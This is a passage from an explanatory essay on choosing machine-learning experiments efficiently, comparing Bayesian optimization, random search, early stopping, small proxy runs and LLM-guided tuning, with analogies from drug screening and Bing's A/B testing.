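The team tries 0.1, even though 0.03 has a higher predicted accuracy, because the model's prediction at 0.1 is less certain and a big improvement is more likely there. Suppose the trial reaches only 76% accuracy. When the team refits the model with all three results, the expected improvement at 0.03, which now lies between two known points, falls from 0.85 to 0.01. The best candidate is now 0.003, on the other side of the best result so far, with an expected improvement of 0.29. Random search would be just as likely to try 0.03 after this trial as before it.

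### The 2020 challenge

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the largest public contest between tuning methods, held from July to October 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Sixty-five teams submitted optimizers, which ran without human help on 60 hidden problems. Each problem was to tune a standard machine learning model on a real dataset. An optimizer proposed eight trials per round for 16 rounds, or 128 trials in all. The organizers took its best result on validation data, rescaled it so that 100 meant the best achievable result, and averaged the scores over the problems.

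The winning optimizer, HEBO from Huawei, scored 93.5, while random search scored 75.8. This is a performance multiplier of only 1.23, but it closed almost three quarters of the gap between random search and a perfect score. Random search would have needed 15,512 trials to match HEBO, about 121 times as many as HEBO used. Turner and colleagues report that the top entries were more than 100 times as sample-efficient as random search. As in the model of random ideas, random search needs a huge number of trials to make up a moderate difference in performance.

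Most teams don't use a contest winner, though. The organizers also ran several free tuning packages on default settings, and these had sample efficiency gains of 1.2 to 21.5 times over random search. Many of the best contest entries were ensembles of several search methods. Their designers had three months to adapt them to this type of problem, and that effort isn't counted in the 128 trials.

The ranking has held up on other problems. *A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data* (2023) found that most of the packages it tested beat random search, but only three clearly stood out, including HEBO.

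### Random search with twice the budget

In 2016, Kevin Jamieson and Benjamin Recht publicized a comparison much less favorable to Bayesian optimization. Jamieson describes the test in *Hyperband*. It covered 117 datasets and two well-known Bayesian optimization methods, SMAC and TPE. Both consistently ranked above random search, but on a random sample of the datasets, the test errors after an hour of tuning were so close that no method clearly won. Random search run at twice the speed beat both. On these problems, doubling throughput helped more than the best experiment selection then available. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk for an award that their 2016 paper received, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) still present this result as the reason they gave up on choosing better settings and looked for ways to reduce the computation each trial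 needs.

In the challenge, random search with twice the budget would have had 256 trials, far fewer than the 15,512 it needed to match the winner. It would have beaten the weakest free package, which had a gain of 1.2 times, but not the best one. So the sceptics' result holds for some tools on some problems, but the challenge shows that Bayesian optimization can do better.

Several differences between the tests could explain why their results differ so much. SMAC and TPE both date from 2011, while the challenge entrants could draw on nine more years of research. The sceptics measured error on test data, but the challenge scored entries on the same validation data that the optimizers used to choose settings. Some of an optimizer's gain on a small validation set is luck that doesn't carry over to new data. If many of the 117 datasets were as easy as Bergstra and Bengio's easiest one, no method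 could have gained much on them.

Comparing Bayesian optimization with random search has changed how researchers test new tuning methods. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing new methods with random search given two, four and ten times the resources. This in effect measures the compute multiplier, or how much more compute random search needs to match the new method.

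Sceptics also point to neural architecture search, in which an algorithm chooses the structure of a network as well as its settings. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method, on two standard benchmarks. The challenge didn't test this, because its problems involved tuning ordinary models. Careful selection helps little when the designers of a search space have already removed most of the bad options, since a random choice is then nearly as good as the best one.

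### More hyperparameters

Jamieson and Talwalkar argue that Bayesian optimization works well with up to about five hyperparameters and a smooth objective, but that the number of trials a Gaussian process needs grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Bayesian optimization also spends its first 10 to 20 trials on nearly random settings because it has to estimate how smooth the objective is.

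But random search also gets worse as the number of hyperparameters grows. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) found that close to the best setting, a few features describe how the loss varies, including the best possible loss and the effective number of hyperparameters. If the loss near the optimum is a quadratic bowl in d dimensions, the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the best is proportional to ε^(d/2). Random search therefore needs 2^(d/2) times as many trials to halve its distance from the best possible loss. That is twice as many for two hyperparameters, four times for four, and 181 times for 15.

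This also changes what the doubled-budget result implies, because Jamieson estimated that the 117 datasets had an effective dimension of about 15. In a bowl with 15 dimensions, doubling the number of random trials reduces the gap between the loss and its best possible value by only about 9%. If that was enough to overtake SMAC and TPE, they had gained almost nothing useful from their trials. At random search's pace, they would have run 200 or more trials on more than half of the datasets. With two dimensions, the same doubling would halve the gap, so losing to it would be much weaker evidence against SMAC and TPE.

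The challenge's models had only a handful of hyperparameters each, so it provides little evidence about high dimensions. In a newer test, *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 hyperparameters of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and repeated the whole search three times. They measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and started every method from settings that gave about 0.991. Random search reduced this to 0.9873 on average and TPE to 0.9768, an improvement almost four times as large. SMAC did nearly as well as TPE.

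More than half of the random search trials crashed because the model didn't fit in memory, compared with 11% for TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these crashes matters more than trying a wide variety of settings. But each crash took less than half a minute, so random search still completed about 250 runs, while TPE completed about 280. The lost runs can't account for much of the difference in results, so TPE must also have chosen better settings among those that fit.

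The same two methods that barely beat random search on the 117 datasets beat it easily here. Perhaps only a few of the 14 hyperparameters matter much, which would make the problem easier than one with an effective dimension of 15. Another likely reason is that a language model's loss is averaged over a lot of text, so it is much less noisy than the error rate on a small dataset.

### Running many trials at once

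The advantage of Bayesian optimization shrinks as more trials run in parallel, because the optimizer has to choose each trial without the results of those still running. In the learning rate example, a team with two machines might run the two most promising trials, 0.1 and 0.03, at the same time. The result at 0.1 makes the trial at 0.03 almost useless, but by then the team has already run it.

A common remedy is to pretend that a pending trial has already finished with its predicted result, then recalculate before choosing the next. If the team pretends that 0.1 reached its predicted 78.4%, the expected improvement at 0.03 drops from 0.85 to 0.27. This makes the optimizer less likely to fill a batch with near-duplicates. But the optimizer still lacks the real result at 0.1, which was disappointing and would have reduced the expected improvement at 0.03 to 0.01.

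In the challenge, optimizers could use new results to choose further trials 15 times, compared with 127 times if they had run one trial at a time. The winner still gained a factor of 121, so a large advantage is evidently possible with batches of eight. If all 128 trials had to start at once, even the best optimizer could do little more than spread them evenly over the settings. In Bergstra and Bengio's simulations, the best evenly spread designs found a hidden target only a few percentage points more often than random trials did, so the compute multiplier falls almost to 1 when all trials start at once.

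Random search trials don't depend on each other, so a team can add machines at any time, stop whenever it likes, and ignore trials that crash. Suppose random search needs 20 times as many trials as Bayesian optimization run one trial at a time, and each trial takes a day. With Bayesian optimization, one machine finishes 100 trials in 100 days. Random search needs 2,000 trials to do as well, but 100 machines can finish them in 20 days. Bayesian optimization therefore suits a team that is short of compute, while random search may be better for a team with idle machines and a deadline.

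### Tuning guided by language models

A Gaussian process starts each problem with no information about what the settings mean. A language model has been trained on text about thousands of earlier training runs, so it may be able to suggest a sensible learning rate before the first trial. Tests in 2026 show that this information helps mainly at the start of a search.

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared standard optimizers with a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on tuning problems from Bayesmark, the collection behind the 2020 challenge. The model either proposed each trial directly or worked as an agent that could write and run its own analysis code between trials. The score rewards a fast start, because 70% of its weight goes to the best result so far, averaged over the search, and 30% to the final result.

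| Method | Score on tuning problems |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.273 |
| TPE | 0.344 |
| TuRBO, a Gaussian process method that searches locally | 0.387 |
| Standard Gaussian process | 0.432 |
| Language model proposing trials directly | 0.519 |
| Language model as an agent | 0.554 |

The agent's lead over the Gaussian process was almost as large as the Gaussian process's lead over random search. Much of the agent's lead came from information about what the problem was. On six tasks from tuning, databases and chip design, the agent averaged 0.595 when it was given the names of the task and its variables, and 0.465 when Chen and colleagues hid them. Adding detailed expert advice to the names lowered the average to 0.569, because some of the advice was misleading.

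Handing the search over to TuRBO after the agent's first trials also worked about as well as using the agent throughout. The combination scored 0.570, compared with 0.569 for the agent alone and 0.475 for TuRBO alone. A stronger model doesn't necessarily widen the lead by much. On the one tuning problem in a comparison of seven models, GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 0.617, but the Gaussian process scored 0.585 and beat three of the seven.

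*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao et al., 2026) let a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, control a Gaussian process. The model could accept the suggested trial, change it or narrow the search. On artificial problems with no description, this combination did about as well as Ax, a standard Bayesian optimization package, while methods that relied on the language model's own proposals sometimes did worse than random search. On neural network tuning, where the model received a description of the training setup, the combination started well ahead of Ax but finished with very similar results, so the description saved some early trials. That head start matters little over hundreds of trials, but a team that can run only ten may stop before Ax catches up.

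Ferreira and colleagues' results for language models are less favorable. The table shows the average over three searches, except for the starting settings.

| Method | Bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 | – |
| Mid-sized language model choosing from the 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 0.9785 | 16% |
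| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rewriting the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing 30% of trials | 0.9739 | 17% |

The mid-sized language model almost never ran out of memory, but it hardly moved from the starting settings and did worse than random search. Unlike Chen and colleagues' agent, it had no tools for analyzing earlier trials, and its extended reasoning was turned off. The best method was the hybrid in the last row, in which the language model is given what CMA-ES has learned and replaces some of its proposals. In one trial with a smaller model, the language model used knowledge that CMA-ES lacks to switch to a memory-saving form of attention and round the batch size to a power of two, which suits the hardware.

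With the mid-sized language model, the hybrid did best when the model chose half of the trials, reaching 0.9746, but it did worse than CMA-ES alone when the model chose 80% of them. None of these comparisons includes the compute used to run the language models. That compute may add substantially to the total for five-minute runs on one GPU, but it would be negligible for runs on a thousand GPUs.

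### What tuning leaves out

All of these multipliers apply to searches over options that somebody listed in advance. In Ferreira and colleagues' test, a program extracted the 14 hyperparameters from the training code, but people chose the range of each. TPE looks for a good combination within those ranges, so it can't discover that the model needs a different optimizer or different data unless those options are on the list.

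Bergstra and Bengio also tried adding ways of preprocessing the images to their list of seven hyperparameters. Random search then needed 32 trials to beat the old grids consistently, up from eight, because many of the new options were harmful. With 64 trials or more, though, it found better models than any search over the shorter list could have found, however efficient.

A language model that edits code is not limited to a fixed list of settings. In Ferreira and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 with this freedom matched TPE but did not beat it, and a much smaller model made no progress. The task may have favored TPE, because a day of five-minute runs allowed hundreds of trials and TPE's list already included the settings that matter most.

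Researchers also change the goal as they learn. Brunzema and colleagues give the example of a team that starts by minimizing a model's error under a limit on its computation, then wants to see the whole trade-off between error and computation. Their agent can redefine the problem mid-search and keep all the earlier results, while a standard optimizer uses the original goal until a person changes it.

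Better tuning still helps with open-ended research. Feurer and Hutter point out that two methods can be compared fairly only if both receive the same amount of tuning. A team that tests a new architecture with the old one's learning rate may reject a good idea. If tuning takes 128 trials per idea, a compute multiplier of 20 reduces that to about six, so the team can give 20 times as many ideas a fair test, provided it can come up with that many.

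## When do small or shortened experiments beat both?

A team can also use proxy experiments, which are smaller, shorter or otherwise reduced runs that use less compute to predict the result of a full run. If a run with a fiftieth of the compute ranked ideas as well as a full run does, the team could test 50 times as many ideas with the same total compute. Few of the selection methods described so far gained that much. But small runs may rank ideas differently from full runs.

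### Stopping bad runs early

Successive halving starts many runs, stops the worst early and gives the rest more training. Suppose a team wants to compare 81 hyperparameter settings, and training one model fully takes 81 units of compute. The team trains every setting for one unit, keeps the best third, triples their training and repeats.

| Round | Settings | Units per setting | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
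| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search takes 405 units, as much as five full runs. Training all 81 settings fully would take 6,561 units, about 16 times as much. If the survivors continue from where they stopped instead of starting over, the search takes 297 units, and training every setting fully would take about 22 times as much.

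The early scores don't have to be very accurate, because the best setting only has to finish in the top third of the first round. In the model of random ideas, the best setting does this about 80% of the time when the correlation between early and final scores is 0.5, and about 99% of the time when it is 0.8.

The team still has to decide how short the first round should be. If it is too short, the team discards settings that start slowly but finish well, as low learning rates often do. To reduce this risk, Hyperband, which Jamieson and his coauthors introduced in 2016, repeats successive halving with first rounds of different lengths. In their example, it starts 81 settings with one unit of training each, then 27 new ones with three units, nine with nine units and six with 27 units, and finally trains five settings fully. It tries 128 settings in total for the compute of 21 full runs. The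 last group is ordinary random search, so Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower than random search, as *DEHB* (2021) notes.

In the original tests, Hyperband was 6 to 70 times as fast as random search. It was more than 20 times as fast at tuning image classifiers with eight hyperparameters, where ordinary Bayesian optimization did not consistently beat random search given twice the budget. Hyperband was 70 times as fast when tuning a method whose training time grows with the square of the amount of data, because tests on small samples are then especially fast. It was 6 times as fast in a search over only three hyperparameters, where random search already does well.

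Hyperband also lost to random search with a doubled budget on the 117 datasets. Many of the models trained in seconds, so starting a run took a large share of the time and stopping it early saved little. On the 21 datasets where smaller samples saved a reasonable amount of time, Hyperband did slightly better than random search with a doubled budget.

### Early stopping in 2026

Researchers still use successive halving, though often less aggressively. *Faynt* (2026) describes using it to train models to play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee. The developers started 16 training recipes for a model with 75 million parameters and dropped the worse half after each round, but every round added the same amount of training. The recipes trained for a combined 31 rounds, compared with 80 if all 16 had run to the end. This ratio of 2.6 is far below the ratio of 22 in the worked case because the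 rounds did not grow and half the recipes survived each one.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) compared search methods for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. They tuned two hyperparameters in simulations based on recorded training runs. With a large enough budget, two methods that stop runs early usually beat random search. But the most consistent method, CQR, completed every run and used earlier results to choose the next setting. It came first in three of the four versions of the simulation. Early stopping could help only a little because the methods could not stop a run until about a fifth of the way through, and with two hyperparameters there are few bad regions to avoid.

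Early scores were still informative. The ranking of settings after 30% of training had a correlation with the final ranking of 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Early scores are less reliable when the runs use different optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as this happens. A team that stops both runs halfway may therefore pick the worse optimizer.

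### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Training a smaller model saves more computation than stopping early, because small models need less computation per word of text and usually train on less text. The simplest way to use a small model is to tune hyperparameters on it and carry them over to a large one. This fails in a standard network because the best learning rate changes with the width of the layers. Each unit in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so the same change to every weight moves its output further. A set of rules called maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. For example, it halves the learning rate of the hidden layers when the width doubles, and the best base learning rate stays about the same.

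*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the best-known test of μP, in which researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the same settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The whole search took 7% as much compute as one training run of the large model.

μP covers width, but a large run usually differs from a small one in other ways too. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirms that the best learning rate carries over between widths but finds that longer runs need lower rates, so it adds a correction for training length. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, worked out rules for depth, batch size and training length as well. They tuned separate hyperparameters for each part of a model with 50 million parameters, then used them without further tuning in a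 run with about 600 times the compute.

The transferred settings still helped, but by less. To match the separately tuned run, a run with one shared set of hyperparameters needed 2.3 times as much training on the small model and 1.32 times as much on the large one. Wen and colleagues found a similar decline with new optimizers, whose speedup over AdamW, the standard choice, fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In both cases, the option that did better in the small test also did better at the larger scale, but by a smaller margin.

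### Choosing training data with small models

Datasets have no known correction rules like μP, so teams train a small model on each candidate dataset and assume the ranking will hold for a large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that looked better with small models also produced the better large model, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

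Comparing two datasets by training models with 150 million parameters identified the better one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Every model was trained on 100 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one. A team could compare all 25 datasets with about half the compute of one large run.

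The choice of measure also matters. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem whatever data it trained on, so its accuracy can't show which data is better. But it may still assign a higher probability to the correct answers after training on better data. Using this probability, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several tests, including two of programming, with 0.01% of the target compute. On two math tests, their predictions were close to chance with either measure.

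Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found another way to make small tests more reliable. Teams usually train every small model with the same learning rate to keep the comparison fair. But each dataset has its own best learning rate, and a slight change to the shared one can reverse a ranking. The usual test also doesn't account for the fact that, at full size, the team will tune the learning rate to the dataset it has chosen. Wang and colleagues instead trained the small models with a tiny learning rate, at most a thirtieth of the usual one. The models learned little, but their ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from large, tuned models. That corresponds to ordering about 90% of dataset pairs correctly. The method takes no more compute than the usual test.

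### When rankings reverse

A ranking at one size can't reveal that a method improves faster than its rivals as compute grows. To detect this, teams fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the compute used to train it:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and α determines how quickly the rest, the removable loss, falls as compute grows. Suppose the removable loss is 1.00 / C^0.10 for an old method and 1.05 / C^0.12 for a new one, where C = 1 is the compute of a small run. The new method's removable loss is 5% higher in the small run, so a team that ran only that test would reject it. The two methods are equal at about 11 times the compute, and at 10,000 times the new method's removable loss is 13% lower. The old method would need 3.9 times as much compute to match that result.

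Two or three small runs per method can in principle show the difference in slope, but small errors in the slope become large errors when extrapolated to 10,000 times the compute. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none chose datasets better than ranking them at one size with the same total compute.

Some rankings reverse between models that are close in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 35 million parameters did better when it repeated a small dataset 36 times than when it repeated it 24 times, while a model with 80 million did better with 24. In Mahadik and colleagues' tests, the rankings of nine settings agreed between models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and also among models with 4, 8 and 14 billion, but every correlation between the two groups was negative.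 The setting that won at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion on all benchmarks combined. Training the 4-billion model itself for 30% of the usual time identified the best setting, so shortening the run was safer here than shrinking the model.

Scaling laws fitted to small models have also misled researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from such fits that developers should spend most of any increase in compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues used.

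### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for improvements of this kind among the main advances in language models between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of normalizing signals inside the network, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings were about the same at every size, so researchers could have measured them correctly with a small test.

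The large exception was the switch from LSTMs, the leading type of language model until 2017, to Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolation to the compute of leading models in 2023 suggests that switching to even an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. This switch and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. So small tests gave accurate results for most changes but greatly understated the benefit of the most important one.

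The estimate of 352 is an extrapolation from small experiments, since the largest model trained had 29 million parameters. It is sensitive to the fitted slopes, and better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that changes in slope had contributed almost nothing. But it used published models, and newer models also used more compute, so such data can hardly separate better methods from larger scale. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the gap widens, though the gap's size in 2023 is uncertain.

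### What a wrong ranking costs

The model of random ideas shows how much of the saving remains when small tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a team has enough compute for ten full runs, and a small run takes 2% of the compute of a full one. The team could test 450 ideas in small runs and give the best one a full run, or test 250 ideas and give the best five a full run each. If small and full results are normally distributed, small runs that rank a share p of pairs correctly have a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)) with full runs, or 0.81 when p is 80%. The last two columns give the number of random full runs that would do as well.

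| Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation | 450 small runs, 1 full | 250 small runs, 5 full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 450 | 250 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 280 | 240 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 80 | 170 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 16 | 70 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 3 | 19 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If the team trusts the small tests completely, ranking errors quickly reduce the compute saved. Lowering ranking accuracy from 100% to 80% cuts the compute multiplier from 45 to 8, and below about 67% the team would do better to skip the small tests and run ten random ideas at full size. Checking five finalists greatly reduces the effect of these errors, giving a multiplier of 17 at 80% accuracy and almost 2 even at 60%.

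The table assumes that errors are random. If a whole class of ideas does badly in small tests but well in large ones, none of them will be among the finalists. This might have happened to Transformers if they had started slightly worse. A team can guard against missing such ideas by reserving some larger runs for those it has reason to think will improve with scale, whatever their small-scale scores.

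### Choosing the size of a test

Experiment selection includes deciding how large a test to run. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this decision with a form of Bayesian optimization that chooses each hyperparameter setting together with how much compute to use for testing it.

The best test size depends on how many ideas the team has. Suppose a test ten times smaller, using 0.2% of a full run's compute, ranks 70% of pairs correctly instead of 80%. With 2,500 ideas, the team can test them all for the compute of five full runs, check the best five, and do as well as about 240 random full runs, compared with 170 for the larger test. With only 250 ideas, the smaller test leaves enough compute to check nine finalists, but the team does only as well as about 100 random full runs. Very small tests suit a team with more ideas than it could otherwise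 try, which is increasingly the case when AI systems propose the ideas.

Small tests also return results sooner, so a team can learn from more rounds of experiments in the same time. Better extrapolation from small tests acts like a larger budget. In the economic model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), a developer that can extrapolate accurately from runs at a thousandth of the largest scale can do 1,000 times as many useful experiments. The factor is smaller if the small runs rank the options imperfectly.

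## What do studies of research productivity show about quality and quantity?

Drug companies can't try millions of molecules on patients, so for decades they have screened molecules with proxy experiments on proteins, cells and animals, and taken only the most promising into clinical trials. These tests have become far cheaper, yet finding a drug has become far more expensive. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, suspect that the tests have also become worse at predicting what works in people.

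### Cheaper screening, costlier drugs

During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Automation then cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds to about a tenth. But inflation-adjusted research spending per approved drug doubled roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly 100-fold rise. Most of that money goes to drug candidates that fail, and candidates fail in trials more often than they did in the 1970s.

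To see how this could happen, Scannell and Bosley built a model in which every candidate has a true quality and a score on a screening test. Both are normally distributed, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. The company takes forward any candidate whose score is above a threshold, and the candidate succeeds if its true quality is above a second threshold. A company that screens more candidates can set a higher score threshold, such as one that only 1 in 10,000 candidates pass.

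The table shows the share of the company's picks that succeed under this model, in a search where one candidate in 100,000 would succeed.

| Predictive validity | 10,000 screened per pick | 100,000 screened per pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.006% |
| 0.4 | 0.18% | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Starting from a validity of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates doubles the success rate, while raising the validity to 0.5 multiplies it by 2.5. Starting from 0.5, the two changes have about the same effect. With a very poor test, one with a validity of 0.1, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the success rate by only 50%, while raising the validity to 0.2 quadruples it.

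This happens because a pick's true quality is, on average, its test score multiplied by the correlation. The top 1 in 10,000 candidates score an average of 3.96 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1 in 100,000 score 4.48, only 13% higher. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the expected quality by 25%. Scannell and Bosley found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation outweighs a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened over much of the range they studied. They think most people in drug discovery would consider such a change too small to notice.

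Adding more mediocre tests doesn't make up for the lack of a good one. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with true quality, the company screens about 14 candidates for each good one it finds. With two tests in a row at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70, if the tests are as closely correlated with each other as with true quality. Of the candidates the single test picks, 69% are good, compared with 64% for the two tests and 66% for the three.

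### Did the tests get worse?

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests become redundant once they have led to effective treatments. Researchers then move on to diseases for which they have no good test, and the average validity of the tests still in use falls. In the middle of the 20th century, researchers often tried drugs on patients early. They could test few drugs this way, but the results predicted very well what would work in patients. Scannell and Bosley also describe an increase in drug approvals from about 2012, which they attribute to better tests for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases.

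The model shows that a decline in validity could have cancelled out huge gains in screening, but it does not show that this happened. Measuring a test's validity precisely would require giving patients many drug candidates, including ones that failed the test, so Scannell and Bosley expect estimates to be educated guesses at best. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review of the field, reports that only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomized human trials. This suggests that animal tests are often poor guides, but it does not show that they have become worse.

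The model allows for another explanation. As existing treatments improve, a new drug has to be better to succeed, so more drugs fail even if the tests are as valid as before.

Research productivity has fallen in other fields too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But output per researcher can fall because good ideas have become rarer, even while researchers get better at choosing among them, so we can't infer from this estimate whether selection has improved.

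### When many small tests win

Internet companies choose new features with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a changed version of a product and the rest get the old one. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask how a company should divide its users among such tests. It can run a few large tests that detect small improvements, or many small tests that detect only big ones.

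In their model, each idea has an unknown true effect. A test with n users measures this effect with a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The company then adopts every idea whose expected effect is positive, given the test result and what it knows about ideas in general.

The best strategy depends on how common very large effects are. Suppose the share of ideas with an effect larger than δ is proportional to 1/δ^α when δ is large. A low α means that the distribution has fat tails, so enormous successes are rare but not vanishingly so. A small test reliably detects only effects several times larger than its error, and adding up the value of all those effects gives:

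value of one small test ∝ n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is 3, the exponent is 1 and doubling the users in a test doubles its value. If α is below 3, doubling the users less than doubles the value, so the company does better to spread its users over more ideas. If α is above 3, small tests miss nearly everything worth finding, so the company does better to concentrate its users on a few ideas. Halving the size of the tests to try twice as many ideas raises the total value by 41% if α is 2, but halves it if α is 5.

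The 2018 draft of the paper, *A/B Testing*, estimated α at 1.15, far below 3, from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, with an average of about 20 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The measured effects had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.5%, or 24 standard deviations. If effects were normally distributed, a result that large would essentially never occur.

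With tails that fat, a test with one million users had 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the total gain by 18.5%. The formula for small tests gives almost the same increase, 18% (1.2^0.925 ≈ 1.18). A later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, lowers the 18.5% estimate to 17% and finds that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains.

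It can be hard to recognize a very successful idea before testing it. *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a textbook on online experiments, describes one of Bing's best ideas, a simple change to how ads appeared that took one engineer a few days. Bing left it untested for months, and it turned out to be worth more than $100 million a year. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, but a simple change has an effect that large only once every few years.

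### Limits of the Bing result

The estimated gain assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the ones Bing already tests. Some evidence supports this. In one area of Bing, reviewers rejected about 20% of finished ideas before any test on users, and their ratings seemed to predict test results poorly. If the reviewers had predicted results well, the ideas they rejected would have been worse than average, and testing them would have gained less.

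The answer also depends on what the company measures. For two measures of long-run Bing use, the estimates of α were about 4, which favors large tests. Bing's engineers consider these measures more important, but they usually base decisions on short-run measures because long-run effects are hard to detect.

*Ranking by Lifts* (2024) points out that the model leaves out false discoveries and the cost of implementing ideas. Azevedo and colleagues had already calculated how implementation costs affect which ideas a company should adopt in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019). If adopting an idea costs nothing, the company should adopt any idea whose measured effect is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. The higher threshold rules out many small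 improvements that were probably luck, but the few enormous ones easily exceed it.

### Parallel projects

The economist Richard Nelson made an early case for quantity in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), which led to a well-known journal article in 1961. He argued that the US Air Force should often develop several competing designs at once during the early, inexpensive stages of a program. He thought this made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

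Suppose the final costs of competing designs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100 million, and a $20 million prototype reveals what a design will cost. Building a second prototype and choosing the cheaper design saves $56 million on average. A third saves another $28 million and a fourth only $18 million, so the Air Force should build three. If each prototype cost $60 million, the Air Force should build only one.

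Nelson's argument therefore supports both quantity and selection. The Air Force pays for several prototypes because it can choose between them before spending most of the money, and a machine learning team does the same when it uses successive halving. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) extends the analysis to projects with highly skewed payoffs and again finds that the best number of trials falls as each trial becomes more expensive.

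### What decides between quality and quantity

Scannell and Bosley's result differs from Azevedo and colleagues' mainly because of the tails of the distribution of idea quality. If idea quality is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 ideas is only 29% better than the best of 100. If the distribution has fat tails with an α of 2, having ten times as many ideas makes the best one about 3.2 times as good on average. With Bing's estimate of 1.15 for α, the best one is more than seven times as good.

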